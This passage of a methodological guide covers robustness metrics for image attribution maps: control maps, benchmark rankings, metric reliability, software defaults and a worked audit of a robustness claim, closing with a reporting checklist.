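| Model with random weights | Maps that resemble the trained model's only at chance level | The maps mostly show the image, not the model |

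The fixed map needs bright and dark areas, because a flat map has no ranking and its correlation is undefined. If the program resets the seed before every map, the "random" map is the same each time and gets a perfect score, which is easy to miss.

Stassin and colleagues expected the fixed map to do best on robustness metrics and the other two to do badly. Max-sensitivity and its average-case version gave that result, but the local Lipschitz estimate ranked the edge detector among the best methods. Stassin and colleagues count this against the Lipschitz estimate.

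The result may be correct, though. A Sobel filter adds and subtracts neighbouring pixel values with fixed weights, so a small change in the image can change the map only by a limited amount. At an edge where brightness jumps by half the full range, the filter's response is 2, and changing every pixel by up to 8/255 alters that response by at most 0.25. The Lipschitz ratio of one such filter is at most 8, whereas a ReLU network's gradient can jump after a tiny change in the image. An edge detector can therefore be robust by this definition without explaining anything about the model, so robustness is little reason to favour an attribution method that is no more robust than the edge detector.

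The random-weights test mainly compares the trained model's map with the random model's map for the same image and class. A method that draws random samples can pass by accident, because its maps change from run to run even when the model stays the same. In tests by Stassin and colleagues, randomly generated maps did well on this kind of control for that reason. Comparing two runs on the unchanged model shows how much of the difference comes from sampling. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) cites studies in which the outcome also depended on how the testers normalised the maps, the order in which they randomised the layers and which similarity measure they used.

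Evaluators can also run the robustness test on the random model. No particular score is correct, because an untrained network can be smooth or rough. But if the random model scores about the same as the trained model, most of the stability probably comes from the architecture or the attribution method.

### How far robustness metrics agree

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that combines 17 attribution methods, 20 metrics and nine datasets of images, 3D volumes and point clouds, with three models per dataset. Each of the resulting 7,560 combinations has scores for 50 inputs. Six of the metrics measure robustness, and the table shows how they rank five of the methods on images, where 1 is the most robust. Continuity measures how the attribution map changes as the image moves sideways.

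| Method | Local Lipschitz | Max-sensitivity | Continuity | Relative stability: input, output, representation | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 4.2 |
| Gradient | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3, 3, 3 | 5.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 12 | 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 6.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 13 | 11, 12, 12 | 8.3 |
| LIME | 16 | 16 | 4 | 17, 17, 17 | 14.5 |

In LATEC, Integrated Gradients is the most robust method on two metrics and below the middle on the other four. It ranks above Grad-CAM on some metrics and below it on others, so the choice of metric is enough to reverse their order. This helps explain why Kowsar and colleagues and the Feature Attribution Stability Suite ranked the two methods in opposite orders on ImageNet.

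The average rank also depends on which metrics are included. The three relative stability metrics give nearly identical ranks but together make up half of the average. If each family of similar metrics counts once instead, Grad-CAM averages 5.7 and the gradient 6.5, which reverses their order.

Klein and colleagues also tested whether a method's ranks varied significantly less across metrics than random ranks would. For Occlusion, DeepLIFT and two other methods, they did in only about 27% of cases, counting faithfulness and complexity metrics as well. For Gradient SHAP and Kernel SHAP, they did in a large majority. Six ranks are often too few to detect real agreement, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that the metrics conflict.

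LIME's last place is weak evidence of how it performs in normal use. LATEC divided each image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches but drew only 10 random samples to estimate the 196 patch scores. With so few samples, two maps of the same unperturbed image would already differ a lot. LATEC used the same setting for Kernel SHAP, which ranked similarly.

Some metrics agree so closely that reporting both adds little. Stassin and colleagues found a Kendall correlation of 0.91 between max-sensitivity and average sensitivity on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, which means that only 3 of 66 pairs of methods changed order. With a VGG-16, the two rankings were identical. Both metrics used the same kind of random sampling, with ten samples per image, so these results don't show that a worst-case search would agree with an average over noise.

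### Whether the metrics themselves are reliable

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, test metrics with a framework called MetaQuantus. It disturbs either the image or the model's weights, first so slightly that the prediction stays the same and then so strongly that it changes. A metric's final score is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

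- how similar its scores stay after the slight disturbance, measured by the p-value of a statistical test
- how often it ranks the attribution methods the same after the slight disturbance
- how clearly its scores change after the strong disturbance
- how often it gives a worse score after the strong disturbance.

On ImageNet, max-sensitivity scored 0.610 and the local Lipschitz estimate 0.615, with standard deviations of about 0.07, so the two are equally reliable by this measure. Robustness and randomisation metrics did best across the datasets. These scores are less reassuring when compared with the 0.5 that a useless metric would get. A metric that ignored the image and always gave method A a 3, method B a 2 and method C a 1 would average 0.5 because it would be perfectly consistent but never react to any change.

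A second problem with the scale is that a metric that draws random samples can hardly score above 0.5 on the first number, or about 0.88 overall. When two sets of scores differ only by chance, the p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5.

The fourth number is hard to interpret for robustness. In one of the two tests, max-sensitivity gave a worse score after the strong disturbance in only about 2% of comparisons. The definition of robustness doesn't require a disrupted model to have less stable maps, so this low rate may not be a fault. Expecting a worse score after a strong disturbance makes more sense for faithfulness. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric doesn't necessarily measure the right thing.

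Later work has mostly changed the tests rather than how they are checked. Neither Kiourti and colleagues nor Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar ran their metrics on control maps like those above.

### Settings that change the winner

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, asked how much someone could skew a result by choosing only among settings common in the literature. They studied faithfulness metrics that remove pixels in order of importance. They combined three sizes of pixel group, three ways to replace removed pixels and the choice of whether to normalise the map, which gave 18 combinations. They searched these for the combination that most favoured one of three methods (LRP, the gradient or Kernel SHAP).

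On a small chest X-ray dataset, they could make any of the three methods rank first. On MNIST, replacing removed pixels with a blur instead of random noise moved LRP from last place to first. The ranking on ImageNet was harder to manipulate. The gradient method stayed first in every comparison they reported, but its lead over Kernel SHAP shrank from 3% to 0.6%.

Their remedy is to rank the methods under every combination and average the ranks. This leaves less room for picking a favourable setting, but it hides how large the differences are, and the ranks depend on which other methods are compared. The published averages also need checking. With three methods, a single ranking can only give 0, 0.33 or 0.67, so LRP's reported ImageNet average of 0.26 with a spread of zero is impossible.

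Wickstrøm and colleagues leave robustness metrics to future work, but these metrics have just as many settings. Three budgets, three values of k, two norms and the choice of whether to take absolute values already make 36 combinations. Most of them take little extra compute, because testers can score the same maps with every k and distance, and only a new budget needs new perturbed images. Testers should fix the list of settings before anyone sees the results, then report how many settings each method wins in and by how much.

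### What the software computes by default

Three open-source Python libraries cover most published robustness scores. Captum mainly computes attribution maps, but it has a function for max-sensitivity, which by default draws ten random images within an L-infinity radius of 0.02. Quantus has all six robustness metrics from LATEC. Its default noise is uniform with a limit of 0.2 for max-sensitivity, and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the local Lipschitz estimate. OpenXAI computes relative stability and focuses on tabular data, so its settings are poorly suited to images. Defaults can change between versions, so a paper should state the library version and the values it used.

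All of these defaults draw random samples, so a good score from any of the three libraries says little about resistance to an attack.

The libraries add noise to whatever numbers they receive, so the defaults shrink if the images are already normalised:

| Default noise limit | Pixel values from 0 to 1 | Normalised CIFAR-10 | Normalised ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, 0.02 | 5.1/255 | 1.0/255 | 1.1/255 |
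| Quantus max-sensitivity, 0.2 | 51/255 | 10/255 | 11.5/255 |

LATEC seems to have this problem. It used a limit of 0.2 for max-sensitivity on all three image datasets, but its preprocessing lists include normalisation for aerial photographs and not for retinal scans. If the lists are complete, the retinal scans received more than four times as much noise as the aerial photographs. For the local Lipschitz estimate, the noise level was 0.0002 for the retinal scans and 0.1 for the other two datasets. Klein and colleagues say they adjusted settings when a metric barely distinguished the methods. This is risky because the methods may simply be equally robust.

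These settings need to change between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet:

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Noise limit equal to 8/255, for normalised images | 0.156 | 0.139 |
| k for the top 2% of pixels | 20 | 1,000 |
| Patch width for removing pixels, as in Stassin and colleagues | 2 | 14 |
| Patch width for continuity, scaled from LATEC | 8 | 56 |

The window for structural similarity is harder to adapt. The 11-pixel window that Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use spans 5% of the width of an ImageNet crop but a third of a CIFAR-10 image at its original size. Shrinking the ImageNet map to 32 by 32 pixels before scoring avoids the mismatch.

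A tester also has to check whether the library removes pairs in which the predicted class changes. According to Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, Quantus assumes that the prediction stays the same but doesn't enforce it, yet they tick this feature for Quantus in their comparison table. The safest option is to filter the pairs before calling any metric.

### Reporting robustness beside faithfulness

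A single combined score would hide the problem that makes both tests necessary. Suppose both properties run from 0 to 1:

| Map | Robustness | Faithfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Method D | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Fixed blob | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

A picture that ignores the model gets the same average score as two real methods. Changing the weights would only move the tie elsewhere. Reporting the two properties in separate columns, or on separate axes of a plot, keeps the information that the average loses. The control maps belong in the same table or plot, so that readers can see how far each method is from a blob or an edge detector.

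If a user needs one recommendation, a threshold works better than an average. For example, a hospital could first drop every method that isn't clearly more faithful than the random map, then choose the most robust of the rest.

The faithfulness scores need their own checks. In tests by Stassin and colleagues, no faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three control maps near the bottom. The results also depended on the colour that replaced the removed pixels. For pixel flipping, the rankings from two colours sometimes had a correlation below 0.2, so the test is worth repeating with several replacements.

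A metric can also favour an attribution method that works the same way as the metric does. In LATEC, Occlusion ranks 3rd on a metric that removes whole regions, much as Occlusion does, but 16th on one that removes pixels in small steps. Kiourti and colleagues point out a similar bias in the metric Robustness-S<sub>r</sub>, which measures how small a change to the most important features can alter the prediction. The attribution method GreedyAS optimises this quantity directly, so its high score is expected.

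A faithfulness test can also show whether a changed map is a fault. The tester removes pixels from the perturbed image twice, once in the order given by its own map and once in the order given by the original image's map. If the class probability falls clearly faster with the perturbed image's map, the model probably started using different evidence. If it falls equally fast with both, the change in the map was unnecessary.

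### A worked audit

A hypothetical paper claims that "method A is more robust than method B on ImageNet". The evaluation used a ResNet-50, 500 random validation images and an attack with a stated budget of 8/255. The reported average top-1,000 intersection is 0.62 for A and 0.48 for B. Method A produces coarse maps and method B produces fine ones. An auditor who has the code goes through seven questions.

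The attack did not check whether the predicted class changed. The class stayed the same on 450 images for A and 350 for B. On the 330 images common to both sets, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.55, so much of B's disadvantage came from comparing maps of different classes.

The two attacks did not use the same perturbation budget. The code for A added the perturbation after normalising the image, which made it about a quarter of the intended size. After the auditor corrects this and adds a prediction check to both attacks, all 500 images provide a valid pair, and the scores become 0.57 and 0.54.

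To check whether the search was strong enough, the auditor reruns it with 300 steps and five restarts, where the paper used 50 steps and one run. B's score falls to 0.35, but A's falls only to 0.56. A's small drop could mean that A is robust or that the search got stuck. The auditor therefore applies the perturbations found for B to A and keeps the worse result for each image, which lowers A's score to 0.52. Applying A's perturbations to B doesn't lower B's score any further.

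To find the chance level, the auditor compares each map with the map of another random image. Maps of unrelated images share 25% of their top pixels for A, which marks large blocks as important, and 5% for B. After correction for chance, A scores (0.52 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.36 and B scores (0.35 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.32.

| Stage | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
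| Shared pairs with the same class | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Equal budget | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Stronger search | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Corrected for chance | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The difference doesn't shrink steadily. An auditor who stopped after the third row would have concluded that the methods were equal, but after the fourth row would have concluded that the paper understated the difference.

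The corrected differences between A and B have a standard deviation of 0.20 across images. With 500 images, the margin of error on the mean difference is ±0.02, so for this model the lead of 0.04 is small but probably not due to chance.

The auditor repeats the comparison on another model, a ViT-B/16. The corrected scores are 0.30 for A and 0.37 for B, so the order reverses. The auditor also replaces the ResNet-50's trained weights with random ones. For both methods, the overlap between the trained and random models' maps is close to chance, so neither method merely copies the image.

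To check whether the result depends on the settings, the auditor had listed 12 combinations in advance: three values of k, two budgets, and signed or absolute scores. On the ResNet-50, A wins nine of them. All three exceptions use k = 5,000, so A's advantage is mainly in the pixels it ranks as most important.

The original claim is too broad, but the results support a narrower one: "On one ResNet-50 and 500 ImageNet images, A kept slightly more of its top 1,000 pixels than B, relative to chance, after an attack of at most 8/255 (0.36 against 0.32). On a ViT-B/16, B did better." If B also scores as more faithful on a deletion test, that result goes in the next column and doesn't change the robustness claim.

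### Reporting checklist

A paper that gives the following lets readers repeat most of this audit without contacting the researchers:

- the method, model, images, perturbations, distance and summary, with the software version and all settings
- the range of the pixel values at the point where the program adds the perturbation
- the retention rate and the number of pairs behind each score
- the number of steps and restarts, and the result of random noise with the same budget
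- the chance level for each method, and the scores of the control maps
- the average difference between methods on the same images, with its margin of error
- results for at least one other model and for random weights
- the settings chosen in advance, and how many of them each method wins
- faithfulness in a separate column, with more than one way to replace pixels
- the code and the score of every image.
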